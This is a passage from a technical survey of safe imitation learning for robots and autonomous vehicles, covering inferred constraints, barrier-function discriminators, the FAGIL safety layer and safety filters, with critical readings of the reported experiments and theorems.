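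Kim and colleagues object that CoCoRL only replays what experts have done before and may do very badly on a new task. The junction experiments partly answer this objection. CoCoRL used demonstrations of left and right turns to learn constraints under which the car could drive straight on safely and with a good return. The objection is probably stronger when there are few demonstrators or they all behave alike.

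CoCoRL also remained safe among more aggressive drivers than those in the demonstrations, while an idealised imitator did not. The imitator repeats the same policies even though their effects change with the traffic. CoCoRL applies its limits to the feature values its policy produces in the new traffic.

### Inferring a limit or correcting the reward

Lindner and colleagues prove that the simpler approach of explaining the expert's caution with a reward alone, without a constraint, can fail. For example, suppose the expert crosses a hazard in a tenth of runs because the budget allows no more. Any reward that makes this behaviour optimal must assign equal value to crossing and not crossing. Always crossing is then also optimal, even though it exceeds the budget.

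Yue and colleagues compare constraint inference with *reward correction*, which keeps the known reward and adds a term that makes the expert's behaviour optimal. Their upper bound on the number of samples needed is lower for reward correction by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, or 10,000 at $\gamma=0.99$. Comparing upper bounds doesn't prove that constraint inference needs more data, but reward correction did learn faster on four small grids.

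A reward correction inferred from demonstrations can fail when the environment changes. Suppose a route through a hazard earns 2, a safe route earns 1, and the expert takes the safe one. A correction of −1.1 in the hazard is enough to explain that choice, since it lowers the hazardous route's total to 0.9. If the routes earn 2.1 and 0.9 in a new environment, the hazardous route's corrected total is 1.0, so the robot takes it. An inferred ban on entering the hazard would still keep the robot out, whatever the rewards.

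The grids showed the same pattern. Yue and colleagues raised the reward at the goal from 1 to between 2 and 15, and the share of random moves from 5% to 10%. Policies based on corrected rewards then entered forbidden squares, while the costs of those based on inferred constraints fell to zero. The theoretical guarantee covers only hard constraints, and only places forbidden in both environments. If the constraint allows some cost (a budget above zero), changes in the environment can also undermine an inferred cost, though it still holds up better than a reward correction when the reward changes.

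### Demonstrations of what to avoid

Some methods learn without practising in the environment, using labelled examples of unsafe behaviour, such as recordings from cars that crashed, and a larger unlabelled collection of safe and unsafe runs. *SafeDICE* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) estimates how much of the unlabelled collection is unsafe, subtracts that part from the collection's occupancy measure, and clones what remains. On five simulated tasks, this lowered the average cost and the share of violating behaviour compared with four alternatives. The average cost of the worst tenth of runs also fell on every task except CartPole, where some starting positions made a violation unavoidable. *SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) learns a cost for each step from labels on whole runs. It trains the cost to be higher on average for groups of unsafe runs than for groups of unlabelled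 ones, then clones mainly the unlabelled runs with a low total cost. With 50 unsafe and 200 unlabelled runs, it was the safest method on four of six tasks, and a method based on ranking runs was safer on one of the others. Neither method gets direct evidence about kinds of accident missing from the unsafe examples.

### Discriminators in the form of barrier functions

A *barrier function* $h(s)$ is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones, and it comes with a rule on how fast it may fall. In its simplest form the rule is

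$$h(s')-h(s)\ge-\kappa\,h(s),$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\kappa$ is between 0 and 1. Suppose $h$ is the distance to a hazard and $\kappa=0.1$. At a distance of 1 m the robot may get 10 cm closer in one step, at 10 cm only 1 cm closer, and so it never arrives. If $h$ is already negative, the rule requires it to rise, which takes the robot back towards safety.

Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation*, build this rule into the discriminator. Instead of an arbitrary network that compares two successive states, they use

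$$q(s,s')=h(s')-h(s)+\kappa\,h(s)$$

and learn $h$. The score $q$ is positive when a step obeys the rule with room to spare. Moving 5 cm closer to the hazard scores 0.05 at a distance of 1 m but −0.03 at a distance of 20 cm. Training raises the score on the expert's steps and lowers it on the learner's. It also pushes $h$ above zero in the expert's states and below zero in the learner's. The learner then uses the score as its reward, as in other forms of AIL.

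The method needs no safety labels because it treats all of the expert's data as safe and all of the learner's as unsafe. As in ordinary AIL, "unsafe" therefore means unlike the expert. The assumption that the learner's data is unsafe becomes less accurate as the learner improves. In states that both the expert and the learner visit, training pushes $h$ up and down at once.

The discriminator also gets help from its input, which includes the robot's position and whether an obstacle occupies the spot beneath it. In the hardware experiment, the researchers recorded the demonstrations on an empty floor, so the obstacle signal appeared only when the learner drove into something during simulated practice. This makes it fairly easy for the discriminator to learn that obstacles are bad, even in new places. The experiment doesn't show that the method can discover a hazard that nobody has built into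 the input.

Vishwakarma and colleagues applied the barrier to GAIL, AIRL and MPAIL, a version of AIL that plans by simulating many short sequences of actions and comparing their learned rewards. The simulated test used a maze with a wall in a position that never occurred in training, and each figure is an average over five training seeds. The hardware test, which left out AIRL, used a one-tenth-scale model car, with five trials in each of four arrangements of obstacles.

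| Method | Collisions, simulation | Task reward, simulation | Collisions, hardware | Reached the goal, hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 20.5% ± 25.4 | −0.03 | 10 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| GAIL with barrier | 0% | 0.30 | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| MPAIL | 12.3% ± 1.8 | 0.46 | 6 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| MPAIL with barrier | 0% | 0.34 | 0 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| AIRL | 0% | 0.25 | – | – |
| AIRL with barrier | 0% | 0.26 | – | – |

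In simulation, the standard deviation of GAIL's collision rate is larger than its mean, so the rate varied enormously between seeds. The MPAIL result is better evidence because its collisions were consistent and the barrier removed them. The barrier also reduced MPAIL's task reward from 0.46 to 0.34.

Plain AIRL had no collisions either, so a barrier isn't the only way to avoid them in this maze. Vishwakarma and colleagues attribute this result to AIRL's reward, which they describe as inherently conservative. During training, plain AIRL earned more reward and had a lower violation rate than AIRL with the barrier. The hardware trials didn't include AIRL, so they don't show whether it would have done as well on the real car.

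Some of the improvement may come from changes other than the form of the discriminator. The barrier versions also used a different loss, a gradient penalty and a higher learning rate, and the planner with the barrier had a replay buffer that plain MPAIL lacked. Earlier studies found that such choices strongly affect AIL.

On the real car, the barrier version of GAIL had no collisions but reached the goal only once in 20 trials, and a car that makes little progress has fewer chances to hit anything. The planning version is more convincing because it also had no collisions but reached the goal 13 times, passing obstacles with an average closest distance of 19 cm. The same planner without the barrier collided six times. If the barrier made no difference and the trials were independent, all six collisions would fall on the version without it only about 1% of the time. Still, 20 trials without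 a collision are compatible with a collision rate of up to 14%.

The barrier doesn't make practice safe either. Collisions became less frequent as training went on, but they kept adding up until the end.

In control theory, a barrier function can prove that a system never leaves its safe states. The proof requires that $h$ is negative in every unsafe state, that some available action satisfies the rule in every safe state, that the model of the robot's movements is correct, and that the controller always chooses such an action. Learning a barrier from data does not guarantee any of these conditions. The learned $h$ can be positive in an unsafe state that no training run reached, and the gradient penalty only encourages the smoothness that would make this less likely. The planner adds up scores across steps, so it can still choose a plan that breaks the rule once if the other steps score well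 enough.

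## Restricting the policy to actions shown to be safe

A barrier that a discriminator learns from demonstrations can discourage collisions, but it doesn't guarantee that none will happen. In *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning*, Geiger and Straehle (2022) obtained a worst-case safety guarantee with a method called FAGIL. It trains a policy with a version of GAIL, but the policy ends in a fixed layer that replaces every action the method can't show to be safe. Training changes how the robot chooses among the remaining actions but can't bring back the excluded ones.

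### When an action counts as safe

An action can look harmless and still make a crash unavoidable, for example if the robot speeds up and no longer has room to stop. Geiger and Straehle therefore call an action safe if the robot will still have at least one fallback, such as braking, that avoids every collision whatever the other agents do.

To calculate this, they use a safety cost $d$ that is positive in a collision and negative otherwise. In their highway experiment, it is minus the distance to the nearest car or road edge. The total safety cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ is

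$$w(s,a)=\min_{\text{fallbacks}}\;\max_{\text{others' behaviour}}\;\max_{\text{later steps}}\;d,$$

and the action is safe if $w(s,a)\le 0$. Suppose that after speeding up, the robot could brake and stay at least 2 m from anywhere a nearby person could walk, or swerve and stay at least 50 cm away. Braking is the better fallback, so $w=-2$. The same fallback has to work against everything the person might do, so the robot doesn't have to predict the person's path.

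No computer can search every possible fallback, so the highway experiment considers only emergency braking and evasive manoeuvres. Leaving out fallbacks can raise $w$ but never lower it, so it can make the method reject a safe action but not accept an unsafe one.

### From one checked action to a range

Accelerations and steering angles are continuous, so the method can check only a sample of them. It extends each result to nearby actions with a *Lipschitz constant* $L$, a limit on how fast $w$ can change as the action changes. If a checked action has a negative cost, every action within

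$$\frac{|w(s,a)|}{L}$$

of it is safe too. With a cost of −2 and a constant of 4, that distance is 0.5. Moving the action by 0.5 can raise the cost by at most $4\times0.5=2$, which brings it to 0 and no further.

Suppose the robot can accelerate at any rate from −2 to 2 m/s². The method divides this range into boxes and checks the centre of each one.

| Acceleration | Cost at the centre | Certified distance | Result |
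|---|---|---|---|
| −2 to −1 | −5 | 1.25 | Safe |
| −1 to 0 | −2 | 0.5 | Safe |
| 0 to 1 | −1 | 0.25 | Excluded |
| 1 to 2 | 2 | None | Excluded |

The centre of the third box is safe, but the certified distance doesn't reach the edges of the box, so the method excludes all of it. Smaller boxes would recover some of these actions but require more checks. The highway experiment divides each of two accelerations into ten intervals, which gives about 100 boxes. At the same resolution, a robot arm with seven joints would need ten million. Geiger and Straehle describe the grid version as practical only in low dimensions.

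A longer horizon also shrinks the certified distance. Let $\alpha$ be the Lipschitz constant of $d$, and let $\beta$ be the largest factor by which one time step can magnify a difference between two states or actions. Geiger and Straehle prove that $L=\alpha\max\{1,\beta^T\}$ is then a valid Lipschitz constant over $T$ steps. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=1.1$, a cost of −2 certifies a distance of 0.30 over 20 steps but only 0.017 over 50.

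A second version of FAGIL checks the corners of each box instead of its centre. If the cost is a convex function of the action, its highest value in a box is at a corner, so the box is safe if all its corners are safe. The proof assumes linear dynamics and a convex safety cost. The highway experiment doesn't strictly meet these conditions, so only the version that checks centres has the full guarantee in that experiment.

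### A layer that adversarial training can work through

GAIL's policy step makes actions with low discriminator costs more likely, which requires the probability density of the action the robot actually took. Moving every unsafe action to the nearest safe value would make this calculation impossible. In the example, every acceleration above 0 would become exactly 0, and a single value with positive probability has no density. Squeezing the whole range of accelerations into the safe part would preserve a density, but it would also change actions that were already safe.

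FAGIL instead leaves actions in safe boxes alone and shifts each excluded box as a whole onto the nearest safe one. In the example, both upper boxes land on the range from −1 to 0. An acceleration of −0.3 can then come from three different proposals, and its density is the sum of theirs:

$$p_{\text{safe}}(-0.3)=p(-0.3)+p(0.7)+p(1.7).$$

If the boxes differ in size, each term in the sum also needs a factor for the stretching. If the original policy gave the four boxes probabilities of 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, the restricted policy has 0.1 and 0.9 in the two safe ones. The algorithm can compute the sum's gradient, so it can use the discriminator's costs to train the network underneath the layer. Geiger and Straehle acknowledge that the layer's jumps at the edges of boxes may complicate training.

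Sometimes a safe action exists but no complete box passes the check. The policy then carries out the first step of the fallback that made its previous action safe, and stores the rest. The proof is by induction. If the robot has a safe action at the start, it also has a fallback. At every later step, it either finds a new certified action, which comes with its own fallback, or continues with the old one. Under the method's assumptions, no run contains a violation, including training runs, because the layer is active then too.

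### Training with the layer or adding it afterwards

Training an ordinary GAIL policy and adding the layer only at deployment would take much less computation. The resulting policy would be just as safe, but it could be much worse at imitation.

Geiger and Straehle prove this for finite sets of states and actions, an expert who always acts safely, and a layer that changes only actions the expert never takes. Suppose the policy trained with the layer is within a total variation distance $\epsilon$ of the expert's behaviour, and that each step costs at most 1 by the expert's own standards. Its total cost over $T$ steps then differs from the expert's by at most $2\epsilon T$. If the policy reaches the same distance without the layer and gets it only afterwards, the difference can be as large as a constant times

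$$\min\{\epsilon T^2,\,T\}.$$

The proof uses an expert who follows another car at a steady distance. At each step, the imitator has a small probability $\delta$ of speeding up by mistake. Without the layer, it then gets too close, reaches an unsafe position one step later, and returns to the right distance, as it learned to do in training. With the layer, the only safe action after the mistake is to pull onto the side strip. The imitator never went there in training and has not learned to leave, so it stays there for the rest of the run.

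With $\delta=0.001$, the original imitator is out of position for an average of about 0.3 steps in a run of 100, and 0.6 in a run of 200. With the layer added after training, the averages are 4.9 and 18.8, so doubling the length of the run nearly quadruples the number of steps out of position. This is compounding error again, triggered here by the safety layer. A policy trained with the layer would have reached the side strip during training, and the discriminator would have penalised it for staying there.

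The theorem doesn't prove that training with the layer achieves a small $\epsilon$. Its upper bound on the loss when the layer is added after training is also very loose. The bound is $4\epsilon T^2/\nu$, where $\nu$ is the smallest share of time that the expert spends in any state it visits. With $\epsilon=0.001$, $T=1{,}000$ and $\nu=0.01$, the bound is 400,000, although the loss can't exceed 1,000. The theorem therefore shows that the problem can occur, but not how large it usually is.

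Tests on robot arms suggest that a safety filter can greatly reduce task completion. In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) trained arms by ordinary imitation, without a discriminator, and put an obstacle on the direct path to the goal. Without a safety filter, one of their two models hit the obstacle in all 20 runs of each task. A filter added at deployment prevented every collision, but the arm's completion rate fell from 30% to 5% on one task and from 45% to 5% on the other, because the filter had pushed the arm into positions that the demonstrations didn't cover.

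To fix this, they varied the demonstrations instead of training with the filter. With the same number of demonstrations but a wider range of paths to the goal, the filtered arm succeeded in 65% and 75% of runs. With demonstrations that went around obstacles, it succeeded in 75% and 90%. The filter was still necessary, because without it these policies collided in 20% and 35% of runs on the first task, and more often with unfamiliar obstacles. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning, is closer to FAGIL. It uses the same filter in training and deployment so that the policy learns strategies that avoid triggering it.

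### The highway experiment

Geiger and Straehle tested FAGIL on about 1,500 recorded car trajectories from the HighD data, holding back 300 for the final test. The learner controls one car's forward and sideways acceleration, and the other cars repeat their recorded movements. Each cell below gives the result for a policy that draws proposed actions from a normal distribution, followed by the result for one that uses a more flexible distribution. The position errors measure the distance from the human driver's path over four seconds.

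| Method | Runs with a crash or off the road | Average position error | Final position error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 13% / 11% | 0.47 / 0.44 | 1.32 / 1.22 |
| GAIL with a collision penalty | 22% / 11% | 0.48 / 0.53 | 1.35 / 1.50 |
| GAIL, layer added afterwards | 0% / 0% | 0.60 / 0.59 | 1.78 / 1.72 |
| FAGIL, checking centres | 0% / 0% | 0.60 / 0.57 | 1.77 / 1.68 |
| FAGIL, checking corners | 0% / 0% | 0.59 / 0.58 | 1.70 / 1.69 |

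The layer removed all violations, while the collision penalty did not reduce them overall and may have increased them. Geiger and Straehle suspect that the small dataset hurt the penalty method. The layer also made the imitation less accurate. The centre-checking version's average error is nearly 30% higher than plain GAIL's, and its final error is 34% to 38% higher.

Training with the layer worked barely better than adding it after training. This supports the theorem only weakly, although a quadratic effect has little time to build up in four seconds.

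The evidence for the guarantee is the proof, not the zeros in the table. With one run for each of the 300 test recordings, zero violations alone would still be consistent with a violation rate of about 1%. The experiment mainly shows that the method works in practice in a setting that fits its assumptions.

### How the assumptions can fail

The proof needs a correct model of how the robot moves. In the highway experiment, the simulator uses the same simple equations as the safety check, so the check's model of the car is exact. *SAFE-GIL* (Ciftci, Chiu and colleagues, 2024) tested a safety filter on a real quadrotor, using a model that assumed the aircraft tilts instantly on command. The aircraft actually tilts with a delay, and even with the filter it collided in two of five runs in one arrangement of obstacles. When the same intervention was simulated without the delay, the quadrotor stayed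 clear of the obstacles.

The guarantee also depends on assumed limits on what other agents can do. A robot that takes half a second to stop and assumes that people move at no more than 2 m/s allows for a person covering 1 m in that time, but someone running at 5 m/s covers 2.5 m. The highway experiment makes a bigger exception by ignoring all cars behind the learner. This is reasonable, because most starting positions would count as unsafe if the experiment allowed for drivers who deliberately ram the car in front. However, the guarantee then doesn't cover being hit from behind, which was a common failure for one of Waymo's simulated drivers.

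Even a correct safety rule can fail if the robot is wrong about where it is. Ciftci and colleagues also simulated an aircraft taxiing along a runway. A filter that received the true position kept the aircraft on the runway. When the filter estimated the position from camera images, it intervened too little and too late. Even with 10,000 extra training images, the aircraft left the runway only slightly less often than with no filter.

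Finally, the method needs a fallback that works. Geiger and Straehle excluded recordings that started in an unsafe state, because the proof requires a safe action at the first step. The basic guarantee also covers only the planning horizon. A longer guarantee needs a fallback that ends somewhere the car can safely remain, because stopping in the middle of a motorway may avoid a collision for the next few seconds but cause one later.

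A learned fallback adds another risk, because intervening more often is not always safer. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) reports a violation rate of 46% without a filter, 2% with one learned filter and 22% with another, although 50 trials are too few for a precise comparison. The worse filter switched to its fallback too often, which took the system into states where the fallback's actions were unreliable.

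### What caution costs

How much a restriction reduces task success depends on how it changes the robot's movements. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) compared two filters on simulated robot arms that had learned by imitation. A barrier-function filter, which pushed the arm away from a moving object, reduced the average success rate to 4%. A filter that kept the arm on its planned path and only slowed or stopped it achieved about 70%, the same rate as when its safety stops were switched off.

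On a real arm that sorted blocks next to a person's hand, the success rates were 43% and 80%. Across three real tasks, the braking filter had no violations in its tests, while the unfiltered policies violated a safety limit in every run. The braking filter relies on the same kinds of assumptions as FAGIL, including limits on sensing errors and on the speed of other objects. It works well if the obstacle eventually moves away, but would keep the arm stopped if a fixed obstacle were on the path.

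In Cao and Borrelli's racing simulation, the expert committed a violation in 31 of 120 episodes without a filter. Adding a filter removed these violations and made the expert's laps less than 1% slower. A filter can reduce performance much more if it has to allow for unpredictable people.

FAGIL is also slow. It takes about 1.5 seconds on an ordinary processor to compute one set of safe actions, and a car travelling at 30 m/s covers 45 m in that time. Geiger and Straehle expect that parallel computing could reduce the delay substantially.

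### Safer policies with no check at run time

Some methods use a safety model to prepare the data or train the policy, then deploy the policy without it. The three methods below build on behavioural cloning or DAgger rather than adversarial imitation.

While the expert drives the robot to record demonstrations, SAFE-GIL adds a disturbance that pushes it towards danger, using a model of the robot to calculate the worst direction. The program records the expert's correction as the action to imitate. The policy therefore learns to recover from near misses that an undisturbed expert would never have shown.

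For a simulated wheeled robot, raising the maximum disturbance from 20% to 60% of the robot's control range lowered the collision rate from 19% to 7% and raised the task cost of the safe runs by 6%. Random disturbances of a similar kind didn't improve safety. The real quadrotor collided in 20% to 80% of runs with cloning, depending on how the obstacles were arranged, and in none of 20 runs with SAFE-GIL. Twenty runs are too few to show that collisions are rare. Ciftci and colleagues also warn that too much disturbance puts the expert in states it can't recover from.

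Cao, Joa and Borrelli (2025), in *A Simple Approach to Constraint-Aware Imitation Learning with Application to Autonomous Racing*, added a learned safety penalty to behavior cloning. They trained a classifier on successful and failed runs to estimate whether a car could still finish safely from a given state. They labeled all states in successful runs as safe and states in failed runs as unsafe unless safe states surrounded them, since a car may have driven well until shortly before it crashed. Training then penalizes the policy for actions that probably lead to unsafe states.

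The resulting policy used only camera images and speed measurements, and it completed 50 laps in a row within 80 rounds of training, while ordinary imitation never got past ten. It was about 18% slower than its expert, averaging 5.665 seconds per lap to the expert's 4.805. These results come from a single starting position, and training stopped when a policy had completed 50 laps for the second time, so they may overstate how well the method works.

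A penalty of this kind can also leave the policy just outside the safe range. Suppose the expert steers at 1.0 and the safe limit is 0.8. A policy that minimises its squared distance from the expert plus ten times its squared distance from the safe range settles at about 0.818, slightly over the limit. A larger weight brings it closer to the limit but never all the way.

Cao and Borrelli's method from October 2026 instead separates imitation from safety. It follows each imitation step with up to eight safety steps, each of which moves the policy's actions towards the nearest safe ones. If every safety step halves the excess, eight of them leave 0.4% of it. In simulated racing, 1% of episodes had a violation, compared with 15% under plain imitation, and lap times were practically the same. The best version with a penalty had violations in 5.8% of episodes, and raising the penalty's weight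 from 0.1 to 10 increased that to 20.7%.

The theory behind the method explains only part of this success. Violations provably disappear on the training states as the number of safety steps grows, provided that each step moves the actions consistently in the right direction. This condition fails in racing, where only 6% to 7.5% of the states needed a correction, but about nine-tenths of the change from the safety steps was in states that needed none.

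The improvement came largely from the data DAgger collected, because a learner with safety steps visited more useful states. A policy trained from scratch by plain imitation violated constraints in 13 of 360 episodes when its data came from an interleaved run, compared with 110 of 360 when the data came from an ordinary run.

The fall from 15% to 1% is a large improvement, but 1% is an average over the tested episodes. Each episode lasts about a minute, so this rate still means more than one episode with a violation every two hours of racing. All seven violations came from two of the six trained policies, one of which failed in 5 of its 120 episodes. The other four had no violations in testing, but that is still consistent with a rate of up to 2.5% for each. The 1% rate is also not a worst-case guarantee, because these policies have no layer to stop an unsafe action in a state that was not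 covered in training. Cao and Borrelli describe a run-time filter as a sensible fallback.
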